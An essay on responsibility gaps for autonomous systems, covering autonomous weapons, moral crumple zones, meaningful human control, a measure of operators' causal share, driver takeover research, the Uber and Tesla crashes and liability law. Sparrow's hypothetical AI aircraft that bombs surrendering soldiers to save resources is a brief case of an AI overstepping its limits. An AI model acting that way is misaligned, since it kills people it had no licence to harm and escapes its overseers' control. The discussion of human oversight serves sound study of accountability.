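Matthias expected society to keep using learning machines, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. He wrote that killing people without this responsibility treats them like vermin.

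Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no targeting error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the machine does it.

He first considers holding the programmers responsible. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

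The commanding officer is usually held responsible for what existing weapons do, and Sparrow agrees. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would take the blame for a decision that the order didn't determine.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer in a way that other people would take seriously, and he doesn't expect machines to be capable of such suffering in the foreseeable future. If they were, they would have moral claims of their own, and an army that sent them to war in place of people would just be sacrificing one kind of soldier instead of another.

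He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to bear the blame themselves.

Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow thought the requirement wouldn't last. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the radio link to the human operator, and an army that removed the operator would gain an advantage. Approval can also involve little human judgment. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon that a computer has marked as hostile already relies on the computer's judgment.

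Sparrow's argument depends on how independent the weapon is. He says a merely unreliable weapon is like artillery, and his conclusion applies only to machines that make decisions in some fuller sense. Other critics think military institutions can provide someone to hold responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility, which would give the victims' families somebody to hold to account. It is less clear that volunteering to take the blame makes a person blameworthy, as opposed to liable, if the decision to send the weapon was reasonable.

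### The moral crumple zone

Elish defines a moral crumple zone as a person who is held responsible for an outcome despite having had limited control over the system that produced it. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish describes several ways this happens. Journalists need an explanation long before investigators have one, and the operator's actions are the easiest to describe. When the official report arrives, journalists may pick out the part about the operator. After Air France 447, American news outlets led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned the faulty speed probes much later. The phrase "human error" encourages this focus because it usually refers to operators' mistakes, although designers make mistakes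 too.

Regulations can have the same effect. A US rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. The rule has stayed the same for decades while computers have taken over much of the flying. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers how the pilot and the autopilot interact. If that interaction causes an accident, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

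The operator doesn't always get the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, whose overdoses newspapers reported as a computer malfunction. By then, months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer, and the operators had had no way to see the overdoses happening. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after accidents that get immediate publicity and in which an operator appears to have had a chance to intervene. She thought self-driving cars would probably create them too, and cited the early coverage of a fatal Uber crash in 2018. Courts can also correct the first impression, as the Paris Court of Appeal did when it convicted Air France and Airbus, although that took 17 years.

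Elish and Matthias could both be right about the same accident. Their accounts seem to conflict, because Elish thinks that people with more control than the operator are often available to blame. But she uses the moral crumple zone to describe who absorbs responsibility when a gap appears, and leaves open why gaps appear. If people want somebody to blame and no one clearly deserves it, the operator is an obvious target.

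### The sceptics

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when a gap is supposed to occur. He defines one as a case where a system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. He then describes an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle, can't predict how it will behave and sends it out without trying to identify the risks. It injures bystanders. The engineer is clearly to blame for being careless, even though the vehicle was unpredictable. Someone who knows of a high risk and ignores it, or who wants the vehicle to hurt people, is also to blame.

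So if responsibility gaps exist, they can occur only when everyone involved took proper care. But people who take proper care with an ordinary machine are usually blameless too when it causes harm. Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to describe behaviour that would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but not if the machine were autonomous.

Königs does not rule out that someone could meet this challenge. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer went further in 2018 and, by Königs's account, denied that gaps arise at all. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard also denies that they arise. As Danaher summarises Tigard's argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if we can trace a harm to people, we can hold them responsible, and if we can't, the demand for somebody to blame has no proper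 target, so there is no gap in either case.

Other sceptics question how independent the machines are. In a paper on what kind of agency to attribute to automated cars and military robots, Nyholm (2017) argues that people supervise and direct these machines and can be responsible for what they do, much as managers can be responsible for the work of their staff. Some philosophers similarly compare these people to the owners of trained animals.

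In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) accept that some harms are blameless and hold designers, manufacturers or regulators indirectly responsible for the rest. They think the real problem is whether those people built the machine so that its risks are morally acceptable. This turns attention to decisions made before an accident, when it can still be prevented.

### Gaps that may be welcome

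Danaher argues that a few responsibility gaps would be good, although most participants in this debate assume that any would be bad. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves something wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator, and whatever they chose, they failed someone they would normally have had a duty to save.

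People facing such choices may persuade themselves that the right answer was obvious, which is comforting but false. They may accept responsibility, which respects the seriousness of the choice but can lead to guilt and unfair blame. Or they may ask somebody else to decide, which only moves the burden. A machine could weigh the competing claims without suffering over the result. Danaher thinks we would get this benefit only if we didn't then look for a person to blame.

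One objection is that the burden moves to whoever chose to use the machine. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for the outcome. On this view, hospital managers who let a program divide a budget between treatments are still responsible for the result. Danaher replies that handing over a decision can be blameless in itself, as when two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator. He adds that if the choice was truly tragic, nobody should have been blamed for it in the first place.

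Another objection is that companies would use machines to disguise their own decisions. After advertisers were able to target antisemites on Facebook, the company pointed to the complexity of its algorithms, and critics accused it of doing this. Danaher answers that before institutions delegate a choice, they should have to show openly that it really is tragic and that the machine is reliable. This safeguard is essential to his argument because an institution that expects criticism has a strong reason to describe an ordinary choice as tragic. He also warns that people who always delegate hard decisions may lose the ability to make them.

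### Where they really disagree

In a variation on Königs's example, the engineer is careful. She tests the vehicle thoroughly, warns people about the remaining risk, and has good reason to think it is safer than a human driver. The vehicle then learns something unexpected and injures a child.

Hardly anyone in the debate would call this engineer guilty. Matthias would say her innocence leaves a gap in responsibility, while Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could call the injury a blameless harm, like many other accidents. Danaher's argument wouldn't apply, since nobody faced a tragic choice. The dispute is largely about whether something is missing when a machine injures a child and the parents have nobody they can fairly resent.

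In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace this to an older disagreement about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, should matter in a theory of responsibility. If holding people responsible is mainly a way of expressing these attitudes, people lose something real when there is no one they can fairly resent. If it is mainly a judgment about who did wrong, the parents may have a claim to compensation and an explanation, but not to having someone to blame.

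One common definition of a gap also requires that somebody would have been to blame if a person had done the task. Königs objects that this depends on which person we imagine. A drunk driver who hit the child would be to blame, but a careful driver surprised by the child would not.

Some of the disagreement is about what "gap" means. Königs argues that responsibility gaps, if they exist, would neither have disastrous consequences nor make a war unjust. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap, like a calamity, has to trouble someone to count as one. That may settle how to use the word, but not whether anyone should worry about harm for which no one is to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

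In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. Longo (2026) sets them out in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for emergency services. In a culpability gap, there is nobody to blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain a decision to others. In a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from public institutions. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent harm. The sceptics' arguments mostly concern the culpability gap. Even if they are right that careful engineers leave no blame unassigned, a hospital may still be unable to tell a patient why its software rejected her.

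### Meaningful human control

The main proposal for preventing these gaps came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and other organisations called for meaningful human control, under which commanders would know enough to make conscious decisions and could intervene when necessary. American policy similarly requires that weapons let people use "appropriate levels of human judgment", and British policy requires that weapons stay under human control at all times.

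Such policies do not specify how much the person has to understand or do. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a philosophical account of meaningful human control that sets two conditions.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people it serves. Suppose a rescue service sends drones to find survivors by their body heat. If the commander learns that people are trapped under concrete, where the sensors can't detect them, the drones should be able to change how they search. If they keep trying to find as many warm bodies as possible, they are no longer tracking the reason for the mission.

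The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person or institution involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have and their own part in producing those effects. This person or institution doesn't have to be the operator.

MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates both conditions. It failed the tracking condition because it relied on one faulty sensor and kept counteracting the pilots. Tracing leads to Boeing rather than the pilots, because their manuals didn't mention MCAS.

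Longo objects that frameworks of this kind assume an unrealistic person who can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness of the situation. An operator supervising a swarm sees only what software has already filtered, combined and ranked. Longo would require only that operators be able to recognise good reasons and respond to them within their role, and would have their organisations review each mission to help them improve over time. These reviews should distinguish between people who were overloaded or lacked the skill, those who broke a rule they should have kept, and those who reasonably disagreed with the rule.

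The objection is stronger against the demand for a "human in the loop" than against tracing, which a designer or an institution can satisfy. But Longo also describes how organisations turn principles into procedures, and procedures into prompts on a screen. In practice, meaningful human control may then require the operator only to tick a box, and the log will record the operator's name.

### Measuring the operator's share

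Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to check whether a person in the loop makes any difference. Their measure concerns causal responsibility only. It uses entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the action that the person and the machine together end up taking, and p(z) is the probability of each possible action. If there are two equally likely actions, the entropy is 1. If the action is always the same, it is 0. The person's share of responsibility is

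Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Y stands for everything the machine has measured, concluded and selected. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know all of this. If the machine's output completely determines the action, the person scores 0. If it tells us nothing about the action, the person scores 1.

Suppose a program advises an official to approve half of all applications and reject the other half. The official departs from the advice 10% of the time, equally often in each direction. Overall, approvals and rejections are still evenly split, so H(Z) is 1. Once we know the advice, there is a 90% chance that the official followed it, and the remaining uncertainty is

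−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

The same calculation gives the other scores below.

| How often the official departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The last two rows show what the measure leaves out. An official who ignores the applications and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, because the model attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the person, whether it comes from good judgment or chance. An official who always does the opposite of what the program advises scores 0, because the advice still predicts the decision perfectly. An official who studies every file and finds the program right each time also scores 0.

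The score also depends on the mix of cases. If the program recommends approval for only one application in ten, an official who goes against 10% of each kind of recommendation scores about 0.69, although the official is no more independent than before.

Douer and Meyer avoid some of these problems in their main example by assuming a rational operator who has independent information and knows how good the machine is. The operator of a weapon must decide whether an object is a target. They compare the operator and the machine by d′, the measure of sensitivity that vigilance researchers use. When the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, the operator's score falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. A sensible operator with poor information mostly follows a better-informed machine's advice, and so may have full authority to overrule the machine but almost no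 effect on what happens.

The score rises again when the operator and the machine's designers value the outcomes very differently. In one comparison, it rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, because the operator had reason to distrust advice that served someone else's priorities.

Douer and Meyer also found that the score can be the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or only has the chance to stop it. This is because their model ignores time and assumes that the operator always makes a decision. A distracted operator might not make one, and the weapon could then fire in the second case but not in the first.

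The measure is most useful for comparing designs before anyone uses them. If a proposed system gives its supervisor a score near zero, a promise of human control means little. The score can't be used to decide who is to blame for a particular death, because it averages over many decisions. An operator who nearly always follows the machine has a low score, but may still be fully to blame for the one time they overruled a correct warning out of spite.

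### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues tested how people divide blame between two drivers who share control of a car. Participants read about imaginary accidents in which the car killed a pedestrian. One driver was the main driver and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

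This is some evidence for Elish's account, and it suggests the bias doesn't depend on slanted news coverage, since the participants read plain descriptions. But the effect was specific to shared mistakes, so people don't blame the human whatever happens. Awad and colleagues worried that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and suggested that national laws might regulate them better than lawsuits would. However, their participants judged short descriptions, while a jury hears evidence and argument from both sides.

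Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible operators themselves feel. They asked 274 people to watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, a sound signalled that control was passing to the participant, who saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system had blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

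Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had contributed less to it and understood less. Those with two, four or six actions didn't differ significantly from one another. Participants could always refuse to act but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because refusing wouldn't have saved the drone.

All the groups rated the developer as about equally responsible, so the responsibility that these participants no longer felt did not pass to the developer. The results for the AI are less clear. According to the abstract, ratings of its responsibility didn't change, but the analysis found a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

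The participants were recruited online for a simulation, so no real drone could crash. Feeling responsible also isn't the same as being responsible, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit the difference by offering "pseudo-choices", extra options that let operators feel responsible without giving them real control. The experiment also showed a conflict between safety and responsibility. In the first nine situations, participants with only one action made better decisions than everyone else. Participants with two actions felt as responsible as those with all six, but they did no better at saving the drone.

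## 2016–2026: Cars that hand driving back to people

Airline pilots practise taking over from an autopilot, and at cruising height they usually have minutes to deal with a failure. Drivers get no such training and may have only a few seconds. How well drivers would cope became a practical question in the mid-2010s, when Tesla was selling cars that could steer themselves on a motorway under the driver's supervision, and other companies were testing cars that were eventually meant to need no driver.

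### Levels of driving automation

In 2014, SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, published the scale of driving automation that most carmakers and regulators use. The most important differences between its levels are who must watch the road and who must act if the system can't handle a situation.

| Level | What the system does | Who must watch? | Who must act if the system can't cope? |
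|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or brakes briefly | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | The system | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | The system | The system |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | The system | The system |

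A Level 2 driver has to watch a machine that rarely fails, a job Bainbridge thought impossible. Level 3 removes that job, but the driver may have to take over after spending the last ten minutes watching a film.

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, two social researchers who interviewed developers of self-driving cars, argue in Technology and Society that SAE's numbered levels of automation mislead people by making more automation look like progress. SAE itself wrote in 2018 that the levels don't rank merit or technical sophistication. Level 3 may even be harder to engineer than Level 4, because it depends on a person being ready to take over. Companies also describe test cars as Level 4 when a safety driver still has to keep them safe, which makes them Level 3 at most by SAE's definitions. Stayton and Stilgoe would rather describe the conditions in which a system works. London's Docklands Light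 Railway, for example, has run without drivers on board since 1987, on tracks closed to other traffic.

### How long a takeover takes

Most early experiments put drivers in an emergency and measured how fast they reacted. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine takeovers, such as leaving a motorway. They had 26 people in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitor the system until it asked them to take over. The participants were aged 20 to 52 and drove at 70 mph, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017).

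The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one. The slowest times don't show how quickly those drivers could have taken over in an emergency, because nobody was in danger and some may not have been hurrying.

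*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover took 2.72 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The studies that compared two conditions directly give better evidence of what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
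|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request to take over instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| An audible request instead of a purely visual one (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

Drivers thus tend to take longer when they have more time, and Zhang and colleagues called for research that separates a driver's ability to take over from the motivation to do so. The effect of practice also makes these results harder to apply to real driving. Participants often know that a takeover is coming, while a driver on the road may go months without one.

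The average of 2.72 seconds can easily mislead. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than their group's average, and that the slow outliers are the ones who crash. Also, almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

Real cars may not give drivers even the average time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes track tests of two cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems couldn't handle. In tests where the cars drifted out of the lane, they issued a takeover request only about half a second beforehand. In everyday Level 2 driving, many takeovers happen without a request because the driver decides to step in. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore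 times the driver's first action relative to the moment the system disengages. These drivers have to notice the problem before they can respond, and reaction times measured from an alarm don't include the time that takes.

### Taking the wheel and being fit to drive

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, found that researchers use "takeover time" in two senses. Some measure the time until the driver physically returns to the controls, though a driver can have both hands on the wheel without yet knowing what is in the next lane. Others measure the time until the driver first steers or brakes deliberately, which is still only the start of manual driving.

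In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 drivers taking back control from automation on a simulated motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In the other, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds, which was supposed to bring inattentive drivers back to the task. In both drives, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to hold the car steadily in its lane.

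Drivers did better after regular handbacks than after handbacks triggered by inattention. Their steering was steadier after about ten seconds, and their eyes settled on the road sooner. This is a problem for any design that returns control as a penalty for distraction, because drivers get the car back when they are least ready for it. The drivers had used the simulator before, so newcomers might have done worse. However, wandering slightly within a lane for half a minute is often harmless on an open motorway.

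The car may also respond differently from how the driver remembers. Popular Science's *New study* describes a Stanford University experiment in which 22 people drove a test car. While the car was driving itself, the researchers could make its steering more sensitive, as it would be at a higher speed. When the drivers took over and changed lanes, they turned too far and had to correct. One of the researchers said that telling people about the change would not be enough, because they have to learn the feel of the steering by using it.

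*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake as a first response but did nothing else to avoid a collision. If takeovers were judged only by response time, these would have counted as completed.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

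| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
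| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as unknown and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors worked, and the system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds. But each time it changed how it classified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. But Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely.

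Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no signal when it began. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only slow gradually, even though braking harder would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful.

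The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies regarded the two as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system working. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations may be optimistic because they assumed perfect sensors, but the NTSB agreed that switching the system off had removed a layer of protection. As with the missing interlocks on the Therac-25, engineers had removed an independent safeguard that the software wasn't ready to replace.

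The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no such activity. Police tests suggested that a driver could have seen Herzberg from more than 600 feet away, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

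Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely and harder to catch. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The operator had driven the same loop 73 times. Cameras filmed her, but managers rarely watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber knew that operators used their phones because it had caught 18 people doing so in less than a year. It had no safety manager for the test programme.

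The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgment. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again, monitored their attention during drives, left Volvo's braking on and no longer used the one-second delay.

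Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was prosecuted. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had a clear duty, a clear view and enough time to react, so she was not simply a moral crumple zone. But the people who decided to rely on a lone observer to brake in an emergency had far more control over the design than she did.

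### The Benavides verdict

Vasquez was paid to monitor an experimental car. Tesla's customers do similar monitoring in their own cars, because Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Carrier Management, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

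Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, and many similar cases had been settled or dismissed before trial, according to Fortune (2025).

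In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If that means three times Tesla's own share, the total would fall to about $172 million. The case is now before a federal appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups argue that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry.

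The jury split the fault, recognising that a driver can be mainly to blame while the manufacturer is also to blame for making his mistake more likely. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages for its own conduct, so its 33% share of the fault is a poor guide to how much the verdict could influence other carmakers.

### Who was driving at the moment of impact?

Tesla's Autopilot has often switched off just before a crash. In 2022, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas ran into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

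Some critics suspect that Tesla switches Autopilot off just before a crash to avoid blame. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since a system may also shut down because it has reached its limits or because the driver has finally braked. Switching it off wouldn't be a very effective way to avoid blame either, because Tesla says its statistics include any crash within five seconds of Autopilot switching off, and American rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds.

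Where NHTSA had video, the stopped vehicles would have been visible for an average of eight seconds, yet none of the 11 drivers with detailed records took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Control technically returned to the drivers in the last second, but they had already failed at their task of watching the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers.

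On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a 30 mph residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a person inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026). The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that he had engaged Full Self-Driving, but its preliminary data show that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why he did this, or the probable cause of the crash.

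*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 in which Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, killing both drivers. Tesla confirmed in its reports to the regulator that a driver assistance system was engaged. But the public can't tell why the cars stopped, because Tesla had the descriptions of the crashes blacked out as confidential business information.

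Another driver hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, seriously injuring two officers. He told police he had been asleep with FSD on, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. Investigators had not confirmed his account at the time of the report, and the Katy case is a good reason to wait for the car's data.

These cases show that knowing FSD was on isn't enough to establish who was in control. At Katy, the driver was controlling the speed while the system was engaged. At Fairfield, if the driver's account is true, he was legally in charge but not actually in control. Judging whether FSD is safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving would require comparable crash rates, which these cases don't provide.

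### Three legal answers

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, sets technical rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. Many countries in Europe and elsewhere apply it, though the United States does not. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023.

Under the regulation, a car that is reaching its limits must issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and must make it more insistent within four seconds. The car keeps driving while it waits for a response. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Throughout the journey, the car must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and awake enough to respond.

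The regulation partly distinguishes touching the wheel from being ready to drive. When a driver takes hold of the wheel after a request to take over, the system may hand over control on that basis only if it also confirms that the driver is paying attention. The car must also record when the system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began a minimal risk manoeuvre. This record would settle many disputes about who was driving, but it would not show whether the driver understood the situation when they took over.

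Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible when a car drives itself. When a person switches on an authorised self-driving feature, they become a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for other things, including insurance and seat belts. A company, usually the manufacturer, must answer to regulators for the driving, and the government can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. It is a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or to give them false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies as a result. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

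The user's immunity ends when they take control, or when the time the car allows for a takeover runs out. The car must still be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested it.

The third answer is a promise from the manufacturer. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz later said it would take responsibility for crashes that its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, caused when drivers used it properly. Such promises can reassure buyers and give the company a reason to be careful. But a company can't take on its customer's criminal liability, and there is plenty of room to dispute whether a driver used the system properly.

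Suppose a driver is watching a film on the motorway when his car asks him to take over. After six seconds he puts the film away, looks at the road and starts steering, but he fails to see a motorcycle in the next lane and hits it. The car's record would show that he was driving. His immunity under the British Act would have ended, and the manufacturer's promise probably would have too. Yet drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed more than half a minute to steer steadily. A court could consider how little time he had, but all three answers move responsibility to the driver at a single moment, although his ability to drive returns gradually.

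### What happened to cars that let drivers look away

Honda leased the first cars with an approved Level 3 system in Japan in 2021, but made only 100 of them. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and then in California and Nevada. It worked only on certain motorways and at first only in slow traffic, though the German version later worked at up to 95 km/h.

In January 2026, Mercedes said that its updated S-Class would come without Drive Pilot, which was expensive to build and attracted few buyers. It shifted its focus to a more capable Level 2 system that works in cities but requires the driver to watch the road. Reuters reported in 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved a Level 3 system because of its cost and doubts about demand.

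Other companies are still developing Level 3 cars. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for limited use on particular roads, and General Motors has announced a car for 2028 that will let drivers take their eyes off the road on motorways.

Too few Level 3 cars have been on the road to show whether they are dangerous. The commercial problem is that the manufacturer takes on more responsibility and pays for extra sensors and backup systems, while the buyer can look away only in a traffic jam or behind another car in good weather. A Level 2 system can work almost anywhere because the driver remains responsible. That gives companies an incentive to make Level 2 systems so capable that drivers hardly ever need to intervene, which is when people monitor worst.

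### Removing the takeover

The alternative is to stop relying on the occupant to drive. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so safety doesn't depend on a distracted passenger taking over.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

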